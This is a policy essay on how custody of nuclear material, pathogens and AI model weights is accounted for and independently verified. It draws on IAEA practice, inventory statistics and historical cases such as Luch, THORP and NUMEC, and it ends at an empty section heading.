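# Insider accounting and independent verification: custody of dangerous materials and AI model weights

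## What custody means and what it takes to verify it

On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was clearing a shared cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move and found 327 forgotten glass vials, six of them labeled as smallpox virus (FDA, 2016). Officially, the virus existed in only two places, a laboratory in the US state of Georgia and a storage facility in Russia, according to the professional society RAPS (2014). The FDA was honestly mistaken about what it was storing.

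Many organisations keep things that could do great harm in the wrong hands, such as plutonium, live viruses, nerve agents and, more recently, the files that make up the most capable AI models. They all have some record of what they keep, and verifying custody means finding out whether that record is true. Nuclear inspectors have been doing this the longest, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out its first inspection in 1962.

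### The terms

The holder is the state, company or laboratory that possesses the dangerous material or model weights. Custody is possession plus a duty to know where they are and who can access them. A holder can have possession without fulfilling that duty. At Bethesda, for example, an outside panel found that neither the FDA nor its landlord, the National Institutes of Health, had made any one person fully responsible for the space and its contents, according to The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems*.

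An inventory is the amount present at a place at a given time. Accounting keeps that figure up to date. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines nuclear material accounting as establishing the quantities present within defined areas and the changes in those quantities within defined periods. The book inventory is the amount recorded at the last full stocktake, plus whatever has come in since, minus whatever has gone out. If a store had 60 canisters at its January stocktake, then received 50 and shipped 10, its book inventory is 100, even if nobody has checked the room since. The physical inventory is the amount people find when they count, weigh or measure what is there. The difference between the book and physical inventories is the material unaccounted for, which should be zero for items that can be counted individually.

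A declaration is the holder's formal statement to an outside body of what it has and where. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, the state must give the agency an initial report on that material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses this report to set up its own inventory for the state, so that inventory starts from the state's own account. The agency then maintains it using later reports and its inspectors' findings.

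An insider is anyone with authorised access, including managers, contractors, temporary staff and the people who do the accounting. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes* (2015), a guide for states and plant operators, describes a malicious insider as an adversary who has access, knowledge of operations or of sensitive information, and time to act. Most insiders are honest, and the everyday form of control is insider verification, in which the holder's own staff check the stock.

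Independent verification is checking by a party that the holder does not control, using evidence that the holder did not simply hand over. An auditor from another firm who reads only the spreadsheets that the client sends fails the second condition. IAEA inspectors read the plant's records too, but they also count and weigh items themselves, take samples for analysis and test how well the operator's instruments measure. Who counts as independent depends on who the holder is. A national regulator may be independent of the company that runs a reactor, but it is part of the state, so when the state is the holder, the verifier has to be a body outside the state.

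### Three claims in one statement

A holder that reports a stock as safely in its custody is making three claims, which are easy to run together:

- Correctness: everything in the records is really there and is what the records describe.
- Completeness: nothing the holder has is missing from the records.
- Sole possession: nobody but the recorded holder has the thing or a copy of it.

An inspector visits a locked room with 100 numbered canisters and a ledger with 100 entries. Counting the canisters and checking their numbers against the ledger shows her that 100 canisters with the right numbers exist. The ledger may still be wrong, because canister 57 could be full of sand. The IAEA lists such dummy items as a concealment method. If she opens all 100 canisters, weighs and samples the contents, and finds that they match the ledger, that supports the ledger's correctness on that day. It is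 weaker evidence about the day before, because the facility may have borrowed material from another facility during the inspection, which the IAEA also lists as a concealment method.

Weighing the listed canisters gives her no evidence that the list is complete. A 101st canister could be standing in a shed across the yard, missing from every list, and nothing in the locked room would be different. To find it, she would have to search places where, according to the paperwork, there is nothing to see. That search would not replace the weighing, because she could search the whole site, find no stray canister and have good evidence of completeness while canister 57 was still full of sand.

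Whether the inspector has learned anything about sole possession depends on what the canisters contain. If they hold plutonium metal, weighing them establishes sole possession of the stock in the ledger, because the same kilogram cannot also be in someone else's room. That is presumably why the IAEA has terms for correctness and completeness but no separate term for sole possession. If the canisters hold freeze-dried virus, they might pass every check of number and weight even though a technician had taken a speck and grown more from it. If they hold computer disks, checking them gives no evidence of sole possession, because someone could have copied the contents without changing a single bit.

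The Bethesda vials contradicted two of the claims. They did contain smallpox virus, according to *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus*, a set of slides by Bernard, the retired admiral who chaired the panel. The FDA therefore did not know everything it held. The belief that only two laboratories in the world held the virus was also false, and would have been false even if both had kept perfect records of their own freezers.

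### Three ways an account goes wrong

Honest error sounds like the most common kind of custody failure. Someone mistypes a number, leaves a box behind in a move, or departs without telling colleagues what was in the freezer. Self-checking can in principle catch all of these errors because nobody is working against the check, and a colleague with an open mind may be enough. In practice, however, people count the items they expect to find and look where they expect to find them.

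Theft by an employee who knows the records is harder to detect. The employee knows which canisters nobody opens, when the next stocktake is due and how large a discrepancy will go unquestioned, and may also be able to alter the records. Self-checking can still detect the theft in principle, provided that the checker is neither the thief nor the thief's friend and that the theft changes something the checker examines. The IAEA's guide is largely about meeting those conditions at a nuclear plant. It recommends a system that tracks the quantity, type, location, use and movement of all the material, can raise an alarm when some may have been removed without authorisation, and afterwards lets the plant identify what is missing.

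The holder's management or government may also deceive outsiders by making a declaration it knows is false. According to the IAEA's list of concealment methods, a state can overstate what it has shipped or discarded, understate what it has received or produced, invent operating data, tamper with the agency's surveillance equipment or obstruct inspectors. Self-checking doesn't help outsiders detect this deception, however skilled the staff are, because the staff report what they find to the people who are responsible for it. An honest employee may tell outsiders, but the outsiders are then relying on a witness against the holder rather than on the holder's own account.

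Two IAEA publications cover much the same accounting records but differ on who is being checked. The 2015 guide gives voluntary advice on protecting the operator from malicious insiders. The safeguards described in the glossary rest on agreements with states, and under them the IAEA checks the state itself. A plant can therefore follow the guide well even if its state is lying about its nuclear material.

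In practice the three overlap. A manager who discovers that a canister has been stolen and keeps quiet about it adds deception to the theft. When the numbers first fail to match, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the cause is a clerical error, a theft or a weapons programme.

### What the holders have

Nuclear material is accounted for by mass, with plutonium listed by the gram. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Apart from losses to decay and transmutation in reactors, which occur at rates physicists can calculate, any material that came in and did not go out should still be there.

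Pathogens reproduce, so a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small one. The amount in a vial therefore matters much less than whether anything in it is alive. Reproduction also makes counting vials a poor way to track pathogens, since ordinary research uses vials up and makes new ones.

As with nuclear material, people can measure stocks of chemical weapons by weighing bulk substances and counting munitions. States that join the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, must declare their stocks to an international organisation in The Hague and destroy them under its inspection, so verification depends heavily on whether the original declaration was complete.

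An AI language model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are stored as files. During training, a program works through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's predictions are good. Anyone who has the files and enough computers can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the policy research organisation RAND (2024), explains why this file is the thing to protect. The file is the product of everything expensive about the model: the data, the researchers' improvements to the method, and the computing. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a thief pays only this running cost. He also needs the architecture,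 the plan for how the numbers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

A thief also escapes supervision. A developer that keeps the weights to itself and lets customers use the model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this to someone who has the file. Nobody can take the file back once it has spread. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

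Model weights are easier to keep in custody than a company's research know-how because they are one identifiable thing. Know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of it can leave in a brief chat, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out. Weights are also bulky, with the largest models running to terabytes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), which treats theft as the problem of getting the weights out to an accomplice, counts that size among the defender's main advantages. It counts the volume of legitimate traffic as an advantage for the attacker, since users expect to make a vast number of calls to the model every day.

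However, model weights can be copied, like the disks in the canister example. SecurityWeek notes that a capable intruder can take the weights without altering the original file, so theft and misuse may go on without anyone knowing. The developer's inventory would still be correct and complete throughout.

The custody question concerns only the weights that companies keep to themselves. Guarding one copy of a model is pointless once its developer has published the weights for anyone to download. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes this practice, known as open weights, in connection with Chinese models.

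Companies have so far answered that question mostly with their own assurances. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reproduces an October 2023 statement by OpenAI that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models to anyone except its partner Microsoft. The statement covers only what OpenAI chose to distribute, so it doesn't establish that the two companies held the only copies. It could be true even if a copy OpenAI knew nothing about sat on someone else's server.

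At the end of September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their model weights, and for an account of their defences. The Reuters reporter Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, adds that few cases of stolen weights are publicly known. Few thefts may have happened, or few may have been detected and made public. Their answers to Khanna cannot settle which is true, because the companies can report only the attempts they noticed and are willing to disclose.

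Plutonium and smallpox virus pose the same difficulty, and states have spent decades on ways to deal with it. The question is whether a holder's own records, kept in good faith and checked by its own staff, can ever replace a check by someone the holder does not control, and whether the answer is the same when the holder is keeping a file rather than a physical material.

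## How a holder accounts for its own stock, and which losses it misses

Nuclear plants probably keep the most exacting accounts of the holders described so far, so they are a good test of how much a holder can learn from its own records. Sealed canisters are easy to account for because staff can count them. Accounting is harder at a plant that converts plutonium or enriched uranium from one form to another, because much of the stock is powder or liquid inside machinery.

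### Closing the balance

Staff first divide the plant into material balance areas. *Nuclear Security Objectives of an NMAC System* (West, 2018), a set of training slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US, describes these as areas where staff can determine how much material enters or leaves each time, and where they regularly take stock of what is inside. Small areas help because fewer people could be responsible for a shortfall in one room than for a shortfall somewhere on the site. A plant guarding against theft by insiders typically uses smaller areas than the IAEA does to check on a state.

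Staff then need places to measure the material, which the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls key measurement points. A tank that hangs from a weighing mechanism is one example. Whenever a batch passes such a point, staff measure it and record it as a receipt, a shipment or some other change. These entries keep the book inventory up to date between stocktakes.

Large plants usually take a full physical inventory once a year. In a store, staff find each item and check its identity and seal. In a processing plant, they also run as much material as they can out of the equipment and measure it. At a large plant this takes about a week, including preparation and sorting out anomalies, according to Lyman's *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, and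 his paper is a critic's assessment of this kind of accounting.

The plant can now close the balance by working out its material unaccounted for, or MUF:

**MUF = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)**

Waste sent for disposal counts as a shipment. Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,980 kg and finds 405 kg at the end. Its MUF is 8,400 minus 8,385, or 15 kg. A positive figure means material seems to be missing, and a negative one means the plant has more than it should. The 405 kg becomes the opening stock for the next year, so the next balance leaves out the missing 15 kg. Unless someone keeps a running total, a plant could lose a little every year without any annual balance showing the accumulated loss.

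### Why the difference is rarely zero

In the US, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the accounting rules for civil plants. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, any difference between the records and the physical count is a serious problem at a site with only countable items, but a processing plant should expect some difference, in either direction. Scales and laboratory tests are slightly off, people write down the wrong number, and some material leaves in waste that nobody can measure well.

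Some of the missing material never leaves the building. Powder sticks to equipment and collects in cracks and corners, and in the accounts it looks like a loss. This is called hold-up. At a plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, it was severe from soon after the start-up in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF had grown to about 69 kg. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%. On 69 kg that is roughly 10 kg, more than a significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg), so the measurements couldn't show that hold-up explained the whole MUF, even if it did.

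The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and recover the powder. Lyman writes that the operator resisted until a US pressure group made the discrepancy public in 1994, and then spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. Most of the missing plutonium had been in the building all along, but the operator took years to find that out.

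Estimates also cause discrepancies. Reactor operators calculate how much plutonium their spent fuel contains, and nobody measures it properly until a reprocessing plant has dissolved the fuel in acid. The gap between the two figures is called the shipper-receiver difference. At the Tokai reprocessing plant, which opened in 1977, the gap had reached 206 kg by January 2003, nearly 3% of the plutonium thought to have passed through the plant. Japan later attributed 147 kg to waste, fuel casings and radioactive decay, leaving 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know those amounts so precisely.

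### The smallest loss a balance can detect

A plant that has lost no material will therefore still have some MUF in most years, so plants need a rule for when MUF should raise an alarm. Suppose that measurement errors scatter a plant's MUF around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ. If the plant sets its alarm at 1.645σ, chance alone will set it off in 5% of years without a loss.

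Now suppose someone steals exactly 1.645σ. The bell curve moves up by that amount and centres on the alarm level, so about half the time the errors will push the figure below the alarm and the plant will miss the theft. To have a 95% chance of raising the alarm, the loss must be 1.645σ larger. The smallest loss the plant can reliably detect is therefore 3.29σ. The IAEA once used the same factor to work out what accounting could realistically detect at a given plant.

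Suppose the imaginary plant's errors come to 0.3% of the 8,000 kg it handles in a year. Then σ is 24 kg, the alarm goes off at about 39 kg, and the smallest loss the plant can reliably detect is 79 kg, or ten significant quantities. Its 15 kg shortfall, nearly two significant quantities, is within the expected error. If a thief took 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 9%.

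The 0.3% is illustrative, and it is lower than the figures Lyman found for real plants. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, then planned in Japan, using the 1% error that the IAEA expected of such plants. He got 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA was still using 1% in 2001, though instruments may have improved since.

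The US limits for the most sensitive material are tighter. The NRC caps the standard error (its equivalent of σ) at 0.1% of the "active inventory", which is the sum of the opening stock, receipts, shipments and closing stock, excluding items that haven't changed. The imaginary plant's active inventory is at most 16,785 kg, so σ could be no more than about 17 kg. The detectable loss would still be 55 kg, or nearly seven significant quantities.

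A plant can also make its alarm more sensitive. Lyman thinks it should, arguing that people accept false alarms at airports for the sake of security. But lowering the alarm threshold from 39 kg to 24 kg would give the imaginary plant a false alarm in 16% of years when no material was missing, and would reduce its detectable loss only to 63 kg. False alarms are also expensive, because under the NRC's rules a large difference that the plant can't explain leads to a fresh inventory and, in the worst cases, a complete shutdown and cleanout.

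A difference below the alarm level is therefore weak evidence of honesty. The NRC warns that even a difference of zero doesn't rule out theft, since a measurement error can cancel out the stolen amount.

### Closing the balance more often

The most obvious improvement is to close the balance more often. Less plutonium goes through the plant in a month than in a year, so the same percentage error is fewer kilograms. For the imaginary plant, if the error depends only on how much material passes through, the sums come out like this:

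| Balance closed | Plutonium handled | Detectable loss at 0.3% error | Detectable loss at 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 8,000 kg | 79 kg | 263 kg |
| Every month | 667 kg | 6.6 kg | 22 kg |
| Every week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5.1 kg |

Miller likewise found that weekly balances would let a large plant detect the sudden removal of 8 kg. But each balance requires a stocktake that takes about a week, so a plant that did one every week would have no time to operate. The alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which instruments estimate what is in the tanks and pipes while the plant keeps running.

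Those estimates have errors that don't shrink when the period is shorter. If the equipment holds about 400 kg and the instruments are off by 1%, each estimate has an error of 4 kg. A balance needs one estimate at the start and one at the end. Their combined error has a standard deviation of 5.7 kg, so the smallest detectable loss is about 19 kg. Much of the benefit shown in the table therefore depends on how well a plant can measure material that is still moving.

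In process monitoring, staff compare what goes into a single machine or production line with what comes out, and look for a change in the pattern. This can reveal a loss long before the next stocktake, which then serves partly as a test of whether the monitoring has been working.

Both methods are best at catching someone who takes a lot at once. Suppose a thief takes 8 kg over a year from a plant that closes its balance monthly, with the 0.3% error. He takes about 0.7 kg a month, which raises the chance of an alarm in any month from 5% to about 9%. The plant would then have about one alarm a year instead of one every 20 months, and a manager could easily attribute the increase to chance.

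If the monthly errors are random, they partly cancel out when added together, and the detectable loss over twelve months would be about 23 kg. If the error comes from a scale that is always slightly off in the same direction, nothing cancels out and the figure is 79 kg. So the plant needs to know what kind of error it has as well as how large it is.

### Luch, 1992

All of this assumes that the person doing the measuring is honest. Leonid Smirnov had been a chemical engineer for more than 25 years at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a nuclear research plant in Podolsk, south of Moscow. His duties included weighing highly enriched uranium, accounting for it and giving it out to research teams, according to Camp's *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. Between May and September 1992 he stole about 1.5 kg of it, enriched to around 90%, and kept it on his balcony.

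Smirnov told the story in Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview for American television (the title has his first name wrong). Inflation had outpaced his salary, and he wanted a new refrigerator and gas stove and hoped to make $500. He got the idea from a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and he stopped stealing when he thought he had about that much.

The plant never noticed Smirnov's thefts. It accepted that its processes would lose about 3% of the material beyond recovery, and he stayed within that allowance, so the accounts gave no reason to investigate. He also worked with the uranium alone, and there were no radiation detectors at the exits.

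Sources disagree on how much Smirnov took each time. Frontline's introduction says 50 to 70 grams. Smirnov said he took one or two vials of roughly 60 grams each, so sometimes about 120 grams. He gave the investigators' total as 1,538 grams, which would average 51 to 62 grams over the 25 to 30 thefts Camp counts. Smirnov also spoke of being able to take about 1% a month, whereas Camp puts the whole theft at 1% of the plant's material.

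Police arrested Smirnov at Podolsk railway station on 9 October 1992, and a court gave him three years' probation the following March. Ewell (1998), in *NIS Nuclear Smuggling since 1995*, a survey of thefts in the former Soviet Union, attributes the arrest to a police operation. Smirnov said the police were after his neighbours, who had stolen batteries from their factory, and he happened to be standing with them. Camp also describes the encounter as unrelated to the uranium.

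Ewell lists seven cases between 1992 and 1994 in which the authorities recovered stolen material usable in weapons, through arrests, undercover buyers, tip-offs and an unrelated search of a flat. No entry mentions a discrepancy in a plant's accounts, although the list describes how the material was recovered and doesn't record when each plant first noticed the loss.

A plant that sets a loss allowance in effect agrees not to investigate losses up to that amount. Some allowance is unavoidable, since processes do lose material. But an allowance set as a percentage grows with the size of the plant, even though the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. At Luch, a 3% allowance was enough to cover a theft of about 6% of a significant quantity. At the imaginary plant with 8,000 kg a year, the same percentage would cover 240 kg of plutonium. Camp recommends basing the limit on the amount that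 would be dangerous, which for theft may be much less than the amount needed for a bomb.

Even with better thresholds, Smirnov would still have weighed the uranium and kept the accounts. The standard remedy is a two-person rule, under which nobody is ever alone with the material, and Camp thinks it would probably have exposed or prevented the theft. The rule works only if the second person pays attention and isn't part of the scheme, and it does little good when their boss orders the fraud. Ewell describes a ring in Kazakhstan that recruited mid-level employees at two metals plants and removed 146 kg of low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for weapons. She also describes a Russian factory director who ordered his staff to falsify customs papers for exports of a radioactive isotope.

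### THORP, 2004–2005

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, lost far more material than Luch, but to a leak rather than theft. The plant dissolved spent reactor fuel in nitric acid to extract uranium and plutonium. In 2004 a pipe began to leak the dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed steel-lined cell. The pipe led to one of the two tanks where the plant weighed incoming material for its accounts, so the liquid leaked out before the plant could weigh it.

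The company's board of inquiry thought the leak could have begun in July 2004, with a major break around 15 January 2005, according to the Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). Nuclear Engineering International's *Culture clubbed* reports that the UK regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, concluded that the leak began before 28 August 2004. By the time anyone saw the liquid, on 20 April 2005, there were 83 cubic metres of it. The regulator estimated that it contained 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, including about 160 kg of plutonium. Lyman puts the plutonium at 190 kg. Both estimates amount to at least 20 significant quantities.

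The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International set out the board's findings by date. The plant handled fuel in campaigns, and for each one the safeguards staff compared the reactors' shipping figures with the plant's own measurements. Around August 2004, the first affected campaign showed a difference of 0.59%, slightly outside the normal range of plus or minus 0.45%, but this worried no one. On 17 March 2005, the next campaign showed a difference of 3%. A second check confirmed the figure, but staff attributed it to the complexity of the calculation, and the plant kept running. Those at a meeting five days later reached much the same conclusion, because early figures for a third campaign looked fine.

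The final figures for the first and third campaigns arrived on 13 and 14 April, at 3.9% and 9%. The operations managers learned only then how worried the accounting staff had become. On 15 April someone requested a camera inspection for that weekend, to take priority over production. The operations managers didn't know the reason for the request and put the inspection off until the Monday. The shutdown came on 19 April, 33 days after the 3% figure.

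There had been earlier signs. A sample taken from the cell's drainage sump on 28 August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. The laboratory's computer link was down, so the result went by fax, and nobody entered it into the system until after the leak was discovered. Two later samples from another sump also contained uranium, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had acted on them. The gauge that should have shown liquid collecting in the sump was stuck. It had set off more than 100 alarms in eight months, and the staff had got used to them.

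Everyone the board interviewed had believed that a loss this large had to be a paperwork error, not a leak. The regulator's investigators also found that staff hadn't considered a leak a credible explanation for the accounting data, according to Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*. Yet a pipe leak discovered elsewhere in the same plant in 1998 had gone unnoticed for years.

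The accounting system performed better than the people who read its figures. Livens and Bodel point out in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the figures could take more than a month to produce after a campaign, and that the system was meant to meet non-proliferation commitments, not to monitor the plant. It still led to the discovery of the leak after the leak-detection systems had failed. Lyman is harsher. In 2001, officials from the operator and from Euratom, the European body that inspects civil nuclear plants, had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational, which he calls a bluff. He found no indication that Euratom's inspectors had spotted the leak sooner than the operator, although they apparently had access to plant data of their own.

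No plutonium left the cell, and the plant later recovered the liquid. But if someone had been taking the material, the 3% figure in March would have looked the same, and the staff would presumably have explained it the same way.

### NUMEC, 1965

The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) processed uranium for the US government in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In the spring of 1965, as it prepared to close out a large contract, it couldn't account for more than 200 pounds (about 90 kg) of highly enriched uranium. Sixty years later, there is still no agreed explanation for the shortfall.

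NUMEC's figures show how a balance can close without explaining where missing material went. The General Accounting Office's *Review of Accountability Controls* (1967), an audit for Congress, records that from its start-up to the end of 1966 the plant received about 21,750 kg of uranium-235, shipped 19,865 kg, reported losses of 260 kg and had 1,625 kg left. These numbers add up exactly because the 260 kg is entered as lost. That loss was only 1.2% of receipts but more than ten significant quantities.

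The company attributed the missing uranium to its unusual processes, one of which it described as extremely dirty and dusty. An official at the contractor Westinghouse confirmed that the job was difficult. On this account, the uranium went into waste or was lost a little at a time. *Nuclear material doled out 'like it was candy' 50 years ago* (Thomas, 2017) suggests that digging up the company's old waste dump may be the only way to find out.

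The other explanation is that someone diverted the uranium to Israel for its nuclear weapons programme. Its best-known supporters are Victor Gilinsky, a former NRC commissioner, and Roger Mattson, a former NRC official. They say in *Did Israel steal bomb-grade uranium from the United States?* (2014) that the evidence had persuaded them by 2010 that Israel stole it. Gilinsky has called that evidence circumstantial. He also argues that unexplained losses in the years just after 1965 were even larger than the famous loss.

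After workers had dismantled the closed Apollo plant, more than 330 kg of uranium-235 was still unaccounted for, most of it from NUMEC's time, according to the National Security Archive's *The NUMEC Affair*. The briefing's main author has also written a book arguing that stolen material armed Israel. Opening up the equipment at Tokai accounted for most of the MUF, but evidently it didn't at Apollo, which counts against the idea that the uranium was stuck in the pipes. The uranium could still be in the dump, or it could have left the plant as poorly measured waste.

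The government agencies never settled the question. The Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the uranium, said it had found no evidence of diversion but couldn't rule it out. The reviewers who examined the case for Congress in 1978 couldn't decide either, and complained that the CIA and the FBI had refused to hand over documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). FBI agents told the reviewers there was circumstantial information pointing to a diversion but no substantive proof.

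Part of the trouble began in 1955, when the Commission decided not to require strict accounts from private companies. It reasoned that "prudent businessmen" would look after valuable material they had to pay for if they lost it, and that criminal penalties would deter theft. But having to pay for losses leads a company to spend on accounting only what the uranium is worth to the company, and the harm from a bomb in the wrong hands falls on everyone else. In 1966 the Commission concluded that it should rely more on formal requirements, and early in 1967 it approved rules requiring certain licensees to have written procedures and take a physical inventory at least once a year.

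### What a holder's own accounts do well

Luch, THORP and NUMEC are famous because they went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often accounting works. Accounting succeeded in a case Ewell describes. In 1992 thieves took a 280 kg fuel assembly from the Ignalina nuclear power plant in Lithuania, and a routine inventory the following year found it missing. Fuel assemblies can be counted, so measurement error could not hide the loss. When pieces of fuel turned up over the next few years, the authorities could trace them to that assembly.

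Internal accounting also covers the days when no outsider is there. West asks her trainees to imagine a plant with the best fences and guards in the world, whose workers drive home at the end of a shift. The guards may have no idea whether any of the workers took something, but the accounts can help to establish this. Staff record transfers as they happen and can check between inventories that items are still in place. They can also investigate a broken seal the same day. If there has been a theft, the police can use the records to work out what to look for and when they have recovered all of it.

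The system is best at detecting large, sudden losses. A missing canister should show up at the next count, and a big enough drop in a production line's output may show up within days if someone is watching the figures. West describes accounting as the main way to detect repeated small thefts too, and the NRC considers physical inventories the most reliable method for detecting slow losses. Both can be right even though Luch missed Smirnov's thefts, because guards and cameras are even worse at noticing a few grams taken at a time. How much the accounts can detect depends on the size of the errors and on who keeps the books.

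Outside checks also need these accounts. The IAEA's handbook treats material accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, with seals and cameras as important supplements. A state under a comprehensive agreement must set up its own accounting system so that the agency has a declaration to verify. When auditors went to Apollo for Congress in 1967, NUMEC's records were in such poor condition that neither the auditors nor the company could establish where the missing uranium had gone.

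## How outside inspectors check a declared stock

IAEA inspectors have usually seen a version of a plant's accounting records before they arrive, because the state sends the agency regular reports. They inspect the plant to check whether those reports are true.

The rules come from INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's standard agreement for states that have promised under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) not to acquire such weapons. Paragraph 7 requires the state to run its own system of accounting and control for all the material the agreement covers. The IAEA must be able to verify that system's findings, and its verification must include "independent measurements and observations". Article 7 of Iran's agreement with the IAEA, in force since 1974, imposes the same two duties.

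The drafters therefore meant the national and international systems to work together. According to an IAEA article about the agreement, the basic idea in 1970 was for a national organisation in each state to lay the foundations for international safeguards, as far as possible. Even a state with perfect records must let inspectors measure its material.

### From the state's reports to a conclusion

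The state first describes each plant's purpose, how material moves through it and where staff measure that material. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the description, because an extra pipe could carry material around a measuring point. The state then reports what material enters and leaves the plant and, after each stocktake, what is there.

Staff at the agency's headquarters in Vienna check whether these reports agree with one another. If one country reports shipping 50 canisters, for example, the receiving country should report 50 arriving. At the plant, inspectors compare the reports with the operator's ledgers, shipping papers and operating records. These checks catch honest mistakes and careless lies, but they miss forgeries in which all the paperwork agrees.

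Inspectors go to the store, count the items, check their identification numbers and measure some of the contents. At a plant that handles powder and liquid, they also look at the material unaccounted for and at whether the operator's measurements keep differing from theirs in the same direction, because a scale that always reads slightly high could hide a steady loss.

The agency uses all this to draw a conclusion about the state. In March 1995 its Board of Governors, made up of member states, reiterated that safeguards should verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations (IAEA, 2013). Counting and measuring a declared stock mainly tests correctness.

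### How many items to check

Opening and measuring canisters takes time, so inspectors usually check a random sample. The sample has to be large enough to give them a good chance of finding at least one bad item if a significant quantity is missing. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe that chance as the agency's measure of performance. Both work at the IAEA, whose formula for the sample size is:

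**n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))**

Here N is the number of items in the store, d is the number that someone has emptied, n is the number the inspectors must check, and β is the risk they will accept of missing every emptied item.

If inspectors check n of N canisters, any particular empty one has a 1 − n/N chance of going unchecked. If d canisters are empty, the chance that all of them go unchecked is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

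Suppose a store has 200 canisters, each containing 0.8 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, enough for a bomb, a thief must empty ten of them, so d is 10. If the inspectors accept a 5% risk of missing the theft, β is 0.05 and its tenth root is 0.741, so they must check 200 × 0.259, or about 52 canisters. Now suppose each canister contains 8 kg. The thief needs only one, so d is 1 and the inspectors must check 200 × 0.95, or 190 canisters.

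The formula is approximate because it treats each empty canister's chance of being missed as independent of the others. For the first store, an exact calculation gives 51 checks, only one fewer than the formula's 52.

The share of the store that inspectors must check doesn't fall as the store grows. With 2,000 of the smaller canisters, they would need about 518 checks, which is still 26%. The inspectors are looking for ten particular canisters, which are harder to find in a bigger store, whereas an opinion poll estimates a proportion and so needs only a thousand or so people even in a large country.

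The sample also has to be unpredictable. Inspectors need the operator's full list before they choose, and the operator must not know the choice in advance. Otherwise he could put the full canisters where the inspectors were going to look.

A cleverer thief would take a little from many canisters, so that each still contained plutonium and set off a simple radiation detector. The IAEA distinguishes gross defects, where most or all of the material is missing, from partial defects and from bias defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Inspectors need better instruments for the smaller defects, but the thief then has to alter more canisters, so fewer checks will find one. For the store with 0.8 kg in each canister and a 5% risk, the formula gives:

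| How the thief takes 8 kg | Canisters altered | Checks needed | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything from 10 canisters | 10 | 52 | Quick test for plutonium |
| Half of the contents of 20 | 20 | 28 | More accurate instrument |
| 5% of the contents of all 200 | 200 | 3 | Precise weighing and laboratory analysis |

In the last row, the formula overstates the number of checks needed. If every canister is short, checking one would be enough, provided the measurement could detect the shortfall. Inspectors can therefore combine many quick tests with a few slow ones. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a presentation on the agency's method, calls this multiple method sampling.

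Suppose the inspectors check their 52 canisters and find nothing wrong. If ten canisters in the stock had been empty, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one had been empty, they would have had just a 26% chance of finding it. The 95% figure doesn't mean they can be 95% sure that nothing is missing, because their confidence should also depend on how likely a theft was to begin with.

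Repeated visits make small thefts easier to detect. If inspectors drew a fresh sample of 52 every month, the chance of finding that one empty canister would rise to about 97% over a year. But by the time they found it, the thief might have had the plutonium for months.

### Keeping track between visits

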